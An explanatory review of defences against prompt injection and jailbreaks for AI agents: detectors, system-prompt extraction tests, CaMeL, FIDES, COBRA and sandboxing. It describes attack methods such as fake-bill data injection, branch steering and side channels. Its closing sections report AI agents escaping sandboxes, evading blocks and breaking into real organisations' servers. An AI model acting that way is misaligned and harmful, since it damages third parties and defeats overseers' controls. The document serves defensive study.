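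Even at that setting, an attacker with full access to the model and detector could almost always avoid detection. One detector looked for activity inside the model that usually precedes a refusal. Attacks optimised to suppress this signal both jailbroke Llama 2 and escaped detection in 78% of cases. The researchers' own detector still caught 85% of adaptive attacks on another model, Vicuna. Both models are small and old, and few real attackers have this much access.

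Jailbreak detectors also raise false alarms over words that sound dangerous, for instance when a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to watch for. Prompt injection creates the opposite problem, because a harmful instruction can look ordinary. *APEX* (2026) notes that filtering depends on telling hostile content from harmless content when it arrives, which fails when an injection is worded like normal material for the task.

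Suppose an email tells the assistant that the electricity company has changed banks and gives a new account number. Either the company or a fraudster could send exactly this message. A filter that reads only the words has to treat both emails alike, so it either lets the fraud through or blocks the real notice. Checking the sender would help, but that requires information beyond the text.

The problem gets worse when users give vague instructions. *ARGUS* (2026) observes that an agent given an ambiguous request has to work out what to do from what it reads, and that existing defences perform poorly on such tasks.

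The results for PIGuard fit this explanation. It held the success rate of fixed attacks to 3.3% on Qwen3-4B but did no better than an undefended model against adaptive attacks. It also reduced the share of users' tasks completed under fixed attacks from 44.5% to 33.8%, probably because blocking a tool result removes the useful information along with the injection.

### PromptArmor

*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) aims to remove injections from tool results while keeping the useful information. It uses an ordinary language model to check whether a result contains an injection and, if so, to copy out the injected words. Software then finds those words in the original, allowing for small differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes them. The agent continues with the remaining text.

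With GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the detector, PromptArmor reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 54.5% to zero. An attacker's goal counted as achieved if any of four fixed attacks worked. The detector missed 0.13% of results containing injections and wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean ones. Under attack, the agent completed more of its users' tasks with PromptArmor than without it.

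GPT-4.1 can apparently recognise injections that it would follow if it were doing the task itself. Older and smaller models are less reliable. GPT-3.5 missed 60% of injections. When the researchers added a definition of prompt injection to its instructions, it missed 16% but raised many more false alarms. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, wrongly flagged 63% of clean results when it didn't write out its reasoning, and missed 76% of injected results when it did.

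When attacks are rare, even a detector with a very low error rate can raise mostly false alarms. If one tool result in 1,000 contained an injection, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean results would raise between five and six false alarms for each real attack. PromptArmor limits the harm from a false alarm by deleting only part of the text, but that part might include information the agent needs, such as an account number.

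Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor against an attacker that adapts. They attacked agents protected by PromptArmor using AgentVigil, a program that rewrites attack templates based on their success rates, and kept the five best templates. Attacks with these templates succeeded in 0.34% of cases with PromptArmor and 36.99% without it.

This result is encouraging, but the test was less demanding than it sounds. When AgentVigil was trained and tested on undefended agents, its best templates succeeded in 70.48% of cases. The templates it developed against PromptArmor were only about half as effective even with the defence removed, which suggests that the search had found little to build on. AgentVigil also looked for a few templates that would work across many cases, whereas Nasr and colleagues' search tailored up to 800 attempts to each case. PromptArmor was not among the 12 defences they tested,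 so we don't know how it would fare against that search.

### Nine ways to protect a secret

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, April 2026) tested a much longer attack on a simpler target. The researchers put three secrets, such as a database access code, into the system prompt of an application built on Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker running on the same model posed as a user and tried to extract them. In each of up to 500 rounds, it sent ten messages, scored the replies, and built on the most promising attempts.

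Each secret that appeared in a reply scored 0.30, and smaller leaks, such as the assistant's name or a phrase from its instructions, scored 0.05 or 0.10. The researchers considered a defence broken at 0.9, which normally means that all three secrets appeared in one reply. They tried nine configurations, including one with no defence:

| Defence | Rounds until broken |
|---|---|
| None | 9 (full system prompt revealed) |
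| Screening of incoming messages by fixed rules and a model | 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Priority labels in the prompt | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| Output filter | Not broken in 500 |
| All of these defences together | Not broken in 500 |
| All except the output filter | Not broken in 500 |

The output filter is application code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks on the two configurations that included it. They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks, or 30,000 in total, so the 15,000 may refer to each configuration.

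They conclude that every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. But in the last row of the table, all the defences except the output filter were used together, and although several were weak, the combination protected the secrets for 500 rounds. Of the 5,000 attacks, 23 leaked something, but the worst scored 0.10, too low to include even one secret.

The configuration with priority labels also described priorities only in the prompt, whereas OpenAI trained its instruction hierarchy into its models. Wallace and colleagues had found the prompt-only approach much less effective than training. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about models trained specifically to resist injection.

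The output filter's score of zero also needs careful interpretation, because the filter and the scoring code both search for exact text from the system prompt. The filter therefore blocks almost anything that could have counted as a leak. A reply that encoded or paraphrased a secret could have passed the filter and still scored zero. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. They also describe how an attacker could learn about a secret from changes in the model's refusals, even if the secret never appears in a reply.

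The study comes from the University of Michigan and Swept AI, which sells security testing, but its warning about short tests is still convincing. With security rules at both ends of the prompt, no leak had scored above 0.05 after 25 rounds, but by round 277 the worst had scored 0.95.

### Why a known secret is easier to protect than a payment

The output filter only checks whether a reply contains one of three listed secrets. It applies the same check whatever the user wanted and however the attacker persuaded the model. Blocking encoded versions of the secrets as well would be harder, but still a fairly narrow problem. A better defense, which Deep and colleagues recommend, is to keep secrets out of the prompt and let separate software use them, so that the model has nothing to reveal.

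Payments have no equivalent list, because the same payment is right if the account belongs to the electricity company and wrong if it belongs to a fraudster. To judge a payment, a program has to determine what the user wanted and whether the bill is genuine, and it may have to get both from text that an attacker can influence. Code can enforce a narrower rule, such as allowing payments only to accounts the user has already approved, but this also blocks the first payment to any new company.

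Even secrets are harder to protect once a model has tools. The model could leak a secret in an email, a file or a web address, so the filter would have to inspect the contents of every tool call as well as the replies to the user.

### When a lower success rate is enough

Training and detectors are relatively easy to add to an existing agent. Fine-tuning adds no computation when the model runs, unless it teaches the model to write out extra reasoning, as RETA does. PromptArmor needs another model call for each tool result but no changes to the agent. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences and found that text filters were efficient, whereas some methods that control the agent's actions used up to three times the resources of an undefended agent. None of the eight combined strong protection with high utility and low delay.

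Most of the fixed attacks that succeeded on unprotected models failed against PromptArmor, MetaSecAlign or RETA. These cheap defences may be enough to make an attack unprofitable for someone who sends the same email to thousands of strangers, and they may be all the protection a developer needs for an assistant that only summarises newsletters.

Defences need to be judged differently when an attacker can keep trying and one success is enough to empty a bank account. None of these results puts a limit on what a new search for attacks might find, so a defence that has survived six kinds of attack could still fail against a seventh. Deep and colleagues advise companies to restrict AI systems that handle sensitive operations to trusted staff until they have verified safeguards that do not depend on the model. They suggest using Swept AI's tools for the verification, which would benefit Swept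 AI commercially, but the advice does not depend on those tools.

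## Keeping untrusted text out of an agent's decisions

Developers can limit what an attack achieves when the model is fooled, instead of trying to make the model recognise attacks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues build on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted content, that content must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They apply this to the agent's answers too, because a link in an answer can carry private data to an attacker.

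Taken literally, this principle would stop the assistant from paying any bill that arrives by email. In practice, the designs based on it allow untrusted content varying degrees of influence.

### The Dual LLM pattern

In 2023, Willison proposed dividing the agent's work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request, makes the plan and calls the tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software passes work between them, storing the quarantined model's answers in variables and showing the privileged model only the variables' names.

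For the electricity bill, the privileged model could use the quarantined model to find the account number in an email and store it as ACCOUNT. The privileged model could then request a payment to ACCOUNT without receiving the number, which the software fills in when it makes the payment. If the email also contains an instruction to empty the user's savings, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no tool for moving money, and the privileged model never receives the email.

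The disadvantage is that the privileged model must act without reading the untrusted text. For example, it can't detect that an email is a reminder about a bill the user paid last week unless it specifically checks for that.

### Six design patterns

The Dual LLM pattern is one of six that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. Each one rules out some kinds of task:

| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up |
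|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any step that depends on an earlier result |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Changing the plan in response to what it reads |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Judgements that need several documents side by side |
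| Dual LLM | A model with tools directs a model without tools, which reads the untrusted text | Planning with sight of the content |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program, which can call tools and quarantined models | Handling cases that the program did not anticipate |
| Context-minimisation | Software removes the user's request from the context before the model writes its answer | Answers that depend on the exact wording of the request |

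An attacker keeps some influence under most of these defenses. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's calendar to their boss. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant fixes the tool calls and the recipient before reading the calendar, so a planted calendar entry cannot change who receives the email, but it can still change what the email says.

The map-reduce pattern gives an attacker less influence over the agent. To collect this month's invoices, for example, the agent has a separate model judge each file and answer yes or no. Instructions in a malicious file can make the model count it as an invoice, but the attacker could have achieved the same result by writing a fake invoice.

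Context-minimisation is meant to keep instructions in the user's message from influencing the model's answer. For example, a customer might try to talk a car dealer's chatbot into a large discount. The software first has the model turn the message into a database query, then deletes the message, so the model writes its quote from the query results alone.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues checked which patterns suited ten applications. They found that three suited an email and calendar assistant (plan-then-execute, Dual LLM and code-then-execute), but only Dual LLM suited a software engineering agent. Coding agents are probably hard to match with a pattern because much of their work is reacting to errors and unfamiliar files.

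### CaMeL and the electricity bill

The best-known example of code-then-execute is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. The paper first appeared in 2025 and was part of an IEEE conference in March 2026. Given only the user's request to find and pay the electricity bill, CaMeL's planning model might write a program like this simplified one:

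```
emails = search_inbox("electricity bill")
bill = ask_quarantined_model("Find the account number and amount due", emails)
send_money(to=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. The search returns two emails, the real bill and the stranger's. The quarantined model reads them and returns an account number and an amount. If the stranger's email asks the assistant to forward the user's bank statements, nothing happens, because the program contains no line that forwards anything.

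The stranger would have more success with a fake bill. If the quarantined model returns the stranger's account number, the program runs as planned and pays the stranger. The fixed plan protects the sequence of actions, a property researchers call control-flow integrity, but the attacker only needs to change one value, the account number. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, call this data injection, to distinguish it from prompt injection. A data injection need not contain any instructions, so training a model to ignore them would not help.

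CaMeL therefore also tracks where values come from. Narisetty and colleagues explain that it gives each value a tag, called a capability, that records the value's origin and who may read it. The interpreter checks these tags against a policy before each tool call. For payments, the policy might require the account number to come from the user or their saved payees. The number in the fake bill came from an email, so the interpreter stops the payment or asks the user about it.

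A more permissive policy could allow a first payment to the electricity company by accepting account numbers from emails that the mail system has verified as coming from the company. The program above would still fail this check, because the quarantined model read both emails together and its answer could depend on either. A better program would first use ordinary code to select the company's email by its sender, then pass only that email to the model.

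According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks using OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. The added security is worth the loss of seven percentage points for a bank or a hospital, but perhaps not for someone who only uses an agent to sort newsletters.

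The guarantee depends on the interpreter being correct. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the use of a restricted form of Python for the programs, because features such as error handling make it hard to prove where information can flow. It recommends a small language designed for security.

### Information-flow labels in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that tracks data in a more general way. FIDES gives every piece of data an integrity label, which is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label, which is public, secret, or a list of the people allowed to read the data.

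When software or a model produces z from x and y, z gets the label

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. So anything made from trusted and untrusted data is untrusted (T ⊔ U = U), and anything made from public and secret data is secret. When labels are lists of permitted readers, the join contains only the readers on both lists. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

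In the bill example, the user's bank balance might be trusted and readable only by the user. The electricity company's email is untrusted, and both the user and the company may read it. A note that compares the balance with the bill is therefore untrusted and readable only by the user.

FIDES checks the labels just before a tool runs, using two basic rules:

- A consequential action, such as a payment, can go ahead only if the decision to call the tool came from trusted data. The same applies to the arguments, such as the account number.
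- A tool can send data only to people on that data's list of readers.

Under the second rule, an injection can still cause the agent to send an email, but the rule limits what the email can reveal and to whom. Developers can combine the rules in different ways. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lets a tool send data if either the call satisfies the second rule or the decision to make it was trusted, so a user can still choose to share something private.

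Data is hard to label once it passes through a language model, because it is hard to know which parts of the context affected the output. To be safe, FIDES treats the output as if all of them did. A single untrusted email in the context would therefore make every later decision untrusted, and the agent could no longer make payments.

To avoid this, FIDES hides a value in a variable if showing it would make the context's label more restrictive. In a list of bank transactions, the planning model might receive the dates and amounts but only a variable name in place of each description. The model can pass the variable to a tool, query a quarantined model about it, or open it, which makes the context untrusted and restricts what the agent can do afterwards. CaMeL, by contrast, fixes the whole program at the start.

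### What the FIDES tests showed

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. With no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none did against either. The protection therefore came from the labels and the checks, while the hidden variables were there to make the agent more useful under those restrictions. They did so in three of the four suites:

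| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

These figures are for tasks without an attack. Averaged over the suites, FIDES completed about 50%, 8 points more than the ordinary agent with the same checks but 34 points fewer than the undefended agent. FIDES did comparatively worst on travel tasks, where the policies allowed most of the tools needed anyway and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables correctly. With OpenAI's o1, a better reasoner, FIDES's average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16 points, and it completed 68% of the travel tasks.

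AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, all in Slack, rather than zero. Costa and colleagues discounted cases like these after inspecting them, for example because the policy allowed the action. But an action the policy allows, such as sending a Slack message, may still be what the attacker wanted.

The labels were also unusually good, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks targeted it. A developer can't know which fields future attacks will target. FIDES can check whether tool arguments are trustworthy, but the policies in these tests did not. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether FIDES would stop an attack that supplies a false account number, and a policy strict enough to stop one would probably have blocked more of the banking tasks.

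### When the next step depends on what the agent reads

Hiding untrusted text works best when the user's request determines the steps. "Summarise my last three emails and send the summary to Anna" always needs the same tool calls, whatever the emails contain, but the calls needed for "Do the tasks on my to-do list" depend on what is on the list. Costa and colleagues classify about 20 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks as the second kind, including over 40% of those in the banking and Slack suites.

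Sometimes an agent needs only a small piece of information, such as whether an email asks for a meeting to be added to the calendar. FIDES can have a quarantined model answer yes or no, and the planning model sees the answer. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable for the calendar tool. FIDES can label the answer as a single bit and let a policy accept it, since one bit is too little to contain an instruction.

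The sender can still influence that bit by writing a convincing request for a meeting. An unwanted meeting is a nuisance, but if the bit is used to decide whether to pay a bill, influencing it may be enough to get a fraudulent bill paid. How much untrusted information a policy should accept therefore depends on what the information is used to decide.

In other tasks, the untrusted text contains the plan itself. Kim and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to find a program's installation instructions on the web and follow them. If the agent finds a fake page, following its instructions may install an attacker's software. The agent would still be doing its assigned task, because the user asked it to follow the instructions it found.

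Prompt Flow Integrity replaces untrusted data with reference numbers, has an agent with restricted privileges read the data, and adds checks where the data could reach a privileged tool. No attack succeeded against it on AgentDojo or on a benchmark of operating-system tasks. On a combined measure of usefulness and security, it scored 55.67% on AgentDojo, compared with 27.84% for an ordinary agent, though it still left many tasks either undone or insecure.

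The usual solution for such tasks is to involve the user. Kolluri and colleagues built the agent PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES. PRUDENTIA can ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once rather than approve ten tool calls. PRUDENTIA also gives its planning model the policies, so the model can avoid opening an untrusted variable when that would block a later step.

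Without human help, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES on AgentDojo. It also reduced requests to the user by a factor of up to 1.9. The tests contained no attacks, and the researchers assumed the user would approve every necessary request. Endorsement seems riskier than approval if the user misses something, because it makes all the text in the email trusted, including a planted eleventh job.

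Kolluri and colleagues also object to the usual way of measuring how much these defences reduce an agent's usefulness. Comparisons like CaMeL's 77% against 84% use an undefended agent that acts without user approval, but real products often ask the user to approve consequential actions. An agent with labels can skip this request when the labels show that an action is safe. On AgentDojo, even basic label tracking reduced such requests by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. The objection is fair for assistants that already ask for approval, but not for those that companies run unattended.

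### Side channels

Labels follow data that moves from one place to another, but an agent can also reveal information through its actions. Suppose the user says to pay the electricity bill today only if their balance is above £1,000. When the company receives the payment, it learns that the balance is above £1,000, even though the payment doesn't contain the balance. Security researchers call this a side channel.

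One such leak reveals very little, but about 14 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify a four-digit code. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two working side channels against their own system. One used indirect dependence, as in the balance example, and the other used errors that an attacker could trigger. The developers also discussed timing leaks, which their implementation reduces.

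Costa and colleagues deliberately left indirect leaks out of FIDES's guarantee. To prevent them all, an agent that had read anything secret would have to avoid almost every action visible to outsiders, which would leave it of little use. They note the same compromise in web browsers and a well-known tracking system for Android phones. This compromise is reasonable for an assistant that pays bills, where the main danger is a wrong payment, but it would be harder to accept for an agent that handles passwords or medical records and also deals with strangers.

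### Wrong labels and misleading answers

The checks depend on the accuracy of the initial labels. Most systems trust everything the user enters, including text pasted from web pages and emails. Narisetty and colleagues also report that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Treating unlabeled data as untrusted would be safer, but a forgotten label would then block legitimate work.

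Even a carefully chosen label can be wrong for a particular decision. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to change the user's password if there has been a suspicious transaction. Costa and colleagues expected FIDES to block the change, but the agent made it after looking only at dates and amounts, which the researchers had labelled as trusted. The amounts are trustworthy in that the bank recorded them correctly, but whoever sends the user money chooses the amount, so a stranger could in principle have prompted the password change just by sending a particular sum.

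Emails raise a similar problem. Mail servers can check that a message came from the electricity company's domain, and a system could label such messages as trusted. This would stop strangers from impersonating the company, but it would not stop a fake bill from someone who has broken into the company's email account.

Neither CaMeL nor FIDES prevents attacks that change only the text of an answer. If a user asks for a summary of their emails, text in one of the emails can cause the quarantined model to write a false or empty summary. The agent makes only the expected tool calls, so the policy has nothing to block. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could also require the contents of a message to be trusted, but an agent under that policy could not send anyone a summary of untrusted emails. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's developers explicitly excluded such attacks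 from its goals.

This matters more if people act on what they read. A false summary that says the electricity company has changed banks could lead the user to type in the stranger's account number. The system would then trust the number because it came from the user.

### Agents that work through a screen

CaMeL and FIDES were designed for tools with clear meanings, such as "send money". When an agent works by clicking on a screen, the same click might open a tab or confirm a bank transfer, depending on what is under the pointer. The agent also normally looks at the screen after every step, and everything on it may be untrusted.

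*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to this setting. The planning model never sees the screen. It writes a program that covers the situations it expects, such as a cookie notice appearing or the browser already being open. At each decision point, quarantined models identify from the screen which situation applies, and the interpreter follows the corresponding branch. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

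The approach works better than one might expect, but it makes the agent much less useful. The benchmark, OSWorld, consists of tasks in ordinary desktop software. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed undefended, the protected version completed 28% with one attempt and 57% within five, which is the figure the paper emphasises.

The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. A version based on FIDES completed about as many tasks within five attempts but used 29.6 times as many tokens, because it reran the planning model with the full history after every step. These ratios apply to work on a screen, where tasks take many steps, so FIDES would not necessarily use so many more tokens with ordinary tools.

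Foerster and colleagues left out the checks on values that CaMeL and FIDES normally make, because it is difficult to write a rule about a click. This allows an attack they call branch steering, in which the attacker gets the agent to take a branch that is in the plan but wrong for the situation. For example, if the plan says to dismiss cookie notices, an advertisement that imitates one can get the agent to click on it and arrive at the attacker's website. The researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm what the first one saw, but attacks got past both.

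### Limiting what each branch can do

COBRA, described in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026), restores the missing checks. Before the agent sees any untrusted content, the planning model lists the websites, operations and values allowed in each branch of its plan. Ordinary software then checks every web request and tool call against that list. This works because a click on "confirm" normally sends the website a request, which has a clearer meaning than the click. During planning, COBRA asks the user for any value the task depends on that neither the user nor an approved source has provided, such as the account number in the bill example.

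Zingrillo and colleagues built a benchmark of 101 tasks for these attacks. Attacks succeeded in 94.4% of the applicable cases against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against a Dual LLM agent with a fixed plan. None succeeded against COBRA, which blocked legitimate actions in only 4 of 138 attack-free runs.

The 89.5% is strong evidence that a fixed plan is not enough. COBRA's score of zero is weaker evidence that COBRA works, because the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action violates the constraints in force at that point, and COBRA is designed to enforce those same constraints. The researchers also ran 1,312 attacks from four existing benchmarks. COBRA stopped all 1,259 it was designed to stop, and the other 53 were of kinds it does not cover.

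COBRA protects an agent better when it has a list of the operations a website offers. In one of those benchmarks, a user asks the agent to comment on a page of the software-sharing site GitLab, and the attacker wants it to add an access key on the same site. COBRA stopped all 19 attacks when it had such a list, but failed to stop 14 of them without one, because it could only allow or forbid the whole site. Few sites publish these lists. A program that generates them found every operation needed for about 70% of the tasks in the researchers' test, and someone would still have to review the results.

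On 361 desktop tasks, with up to five attempts at each, the effect on utility depended on the models:

| Model | Ordinary agent | COBRA |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, with GPT-5 as COBRA's planner | 23.5% | 36.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 in both roles | 42.1% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles | 51.0% | 38.8% |

The gain in the first row comes from adding a much stronger planner to a small model. In the other two rows, which use the same model with and without the defence, COBRA completed between a quarter and two-fifths fewer tasks. Zingrillo and colleagues attribute this drop to the difficulty of predicting what will be on the screen. They suggest training planning models for this kind of work, which might recover some of the loss.

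Systems with several agents give attackers another route, because one agent may pass an injection from a database or web page to the others. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) examines how to extend CaMeL to such systems.

COBRA is also limited to checking what a request contains. An online shop may display a total price but send only the item numbers when the user pays, so COBRA has to rely on the quarantined model to read the price from the screen, where an advertisement could show a false one. COBRA cannot distinguish an abusive comment from a harmless one posted through the same form. Some actions never pass through a web request or tool call that COBRA can inspect, such as an email program sending a message over its own protocol or a desktop application writing directly to the computer's files.

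## Sandboxes for the code that agents run

COBRA cannot inspect a desktop program that writes directly to the computer's files, but a sandbox can restrict such a program. A sandbox is a computing environment that limits which files, networks and systems a program can reach. The operating system or the hardware enforces the limits, so they apply whether the program is correct, faulty or malicious. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety, places this kind of defence at the point where a model's decisions become real actions. Mistakes there have real side effects, so developers increasingly try to contain mistakes as well as prevent them.

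### What a sandbox limits

Suppose the bill-paying assistant writes a short program to read a year of electricity bills and work out why the last one was so high. One bill is a fake, and an instruction planted in it leads the model to add code that searches for saved passwords. Run directly on the user's computer, the program could open any file that the user can open. A sandbox could restrict four things:

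- Files: the program can read the folder of bills and write its results to one other folder.
- Processes: it cannot see or change other running programs, such as the user's browser.
- Network: it has no connection, or can reach only a few named addresses.
- Credentials: the sandbox contains no passwords or access keys for it to find.

File limits and network limits are much weaker alone than together. If only its file access is limited, the program could send a stranger the bills it is allowed to read, or attack other computers. If only its network access is blocked, it could delete the user's photos, or change the settings of another program that has a connection so that the other program sends the data out.

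### Containers and virtual machines

A container is a group of ordinary processes that the operating system restricts to part of the machine. Containers start quickly and use little memory, but they all share the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system that controls files, memory and devices. A single flaw in that kernel can let a program escape its container and take control of the host.

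A virtual machine has its own kernel, running on simulated hardware. A program that takes control of this kernel is still inside the virtual machine, and to get out it must exploit another flaw, in the software or hardware that keeps virtual machines apart. A microVM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts faster and contains less code to attack.

Google's Gemini agent browses websites and runs code in microVMs in Google's cloud by default, which keeps the code off the user's own computer, according to Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*. Google's security teams attacked the whole system before launch, but the company gives no success rates, so its account doesn't show how well the design works. OpenAI used containers for its models' training and test runs until July 2026, when it began to require microVMs.

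### Lists of permitted destinations

The safest setting is no network connection, but many coding agents, like the Qwen team's, need to install software or read documentation. A common compromise is to send all traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that allows requests only to destinations on a list. The sandbox must have no other connection, or a program inside it could bypass the proxy.

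Google applies fixed rules of this kind to the addresses that Gemini can open or send information to. These rules are useful even when the agent only reads web pages, because a web address can contain private data.

A list of forbidden destinations is much weaker than a list of permitted ones, as a test by Trajectory Labs in late October 2026 showed. The testers gave 80 agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon ten maths problems that did not exist, and let them look for answers on the website of Epoch AI, the organisation behind the benchmark. According to Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni*, the agents tried to break into the site. With Epoch AI's agreement, the testers continued with a local copy, but the agents looked for the real site, and when the testers blocked one route to it, the agents found another. A proxy that permitted only the copy should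 have blocked all those routes from the start.

Code in a sandbox can also misuse the destinations it is permitted to reach. A proxy often checks where data is going but not what the data contains, so a permitted site that accepts uploads could receive stolen files. A permitted service may also forward requests to addresses that are not on the list. Developers therefore have to secure every service on the list as carefully as the sandbox.

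### Credentials and disposable environments

A program that can read an access key can copy it, and whoever receives the copy can use it after the sandbox is gone. Developers can avoid this by having a proxy hold the key and attach it to approved requests as they leave the sandbox. Anthropic asks outside organisations that run cybersecurity tests on its unreleased models to keep the keys for the model's own service outside the test environment (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Similarly, Google's password manager can fill in a login without showing the password to the model, on sites the user has approved. The agent can still misuse the account once it is signed in, so what each credential allows also matters.

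Many sandboxes are disposable. The software creates a new one for each task and deletes it afterwards, along with any malicious program or altered setting inside. Deleting the sandbox does not undo a message already sent or a change made on another computer. The protection also fails if the sandbox can write to something that outlasts it. OpenAI gave each run its own container, but many runs shared an internal server for software packages, where agents left files and messages that agents in later runs found.

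### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the filters that normally block such work, which left the sandbox as one of the main protections. The agents were meant to have no direct access to the internet and to get any software they needed from the package server.

According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the agents tried to find the answers online instead of solving the tasks. They got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the package server, and then used login details that other people had left exposed on the internet. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator control of a cluster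 of Hugging Face's machines and, later, of one of OpenAI's own. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop them:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet against the rules | An internal team saw this at around the same time |
| 26–27 June | Took control of the package server and scanned the internal network | Staff traced an alert to the test but advised that it did not need to stop |
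| 4–7 July | Overloaded the package server until it failed | Found the compromise, rebuilt the server and resumed cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again | Did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
| 19–20 July | Took control of more of OpenAI's research systems | Investigated an alert and found the link to Hugging Face |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company had contained it by 16 July, when it published a disclosure without knowing who was responsible. The agents had carried out tens of thousands of actions over one weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), so an alert that nobody read until Monday would have come too late.

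OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The events in the table, especially the June decision to let the test continue, support Axios' account. In early July, OpenAI closed the flaws it knew about, but the agents still had access to a complicated server that could reach the internet, and they found another flaw in it within about two days.

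After the July alert, OpenAI first blocked all outgoing connections from these sandboxes and later removed the package server from the environment. It is now restricting outgoing traffic to approved destinations. High-risk code must run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, one at the sandbox and one around the wider group of computers. OpenAI is also adding controls to stop a compromised program from changing its own network limits. These measures are meant to ensure that a single undiscovered flaw is no longer enough for code to get out.

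In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* that an internal OpenAI model had tried to reach the internet after its sandbox's proxy failed.

### An open connection in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found. Anthropic's models had been looking for hidden data in simulated networks run by Irregular, a testing company. The networks were meant to have no internet access, and the prompt told the models that they had none, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

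In six runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The most serious case exposed credentials and a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the second case, malicious software that a model had published online ran on 15 real systems, and the model used what it collected to break into a security company's infrastructure. In the third, a model compromised a company's web application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

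The earliest of these runs dated from April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found all three incidents by the next day and started to notify the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records its first search had missed. It then widened the search from about 141,000 test runs to roughly 481 million transcripts.

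Stronger isolation might have stopped OpenAI's agents, but it would have made no difference here, because the models didn't need to break out of anything. Watching a few trial runs would probably not have revealed the problem either, since it showed up in only six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But anyone who tried to open a web page from inside the test environment would have found the connection at once.

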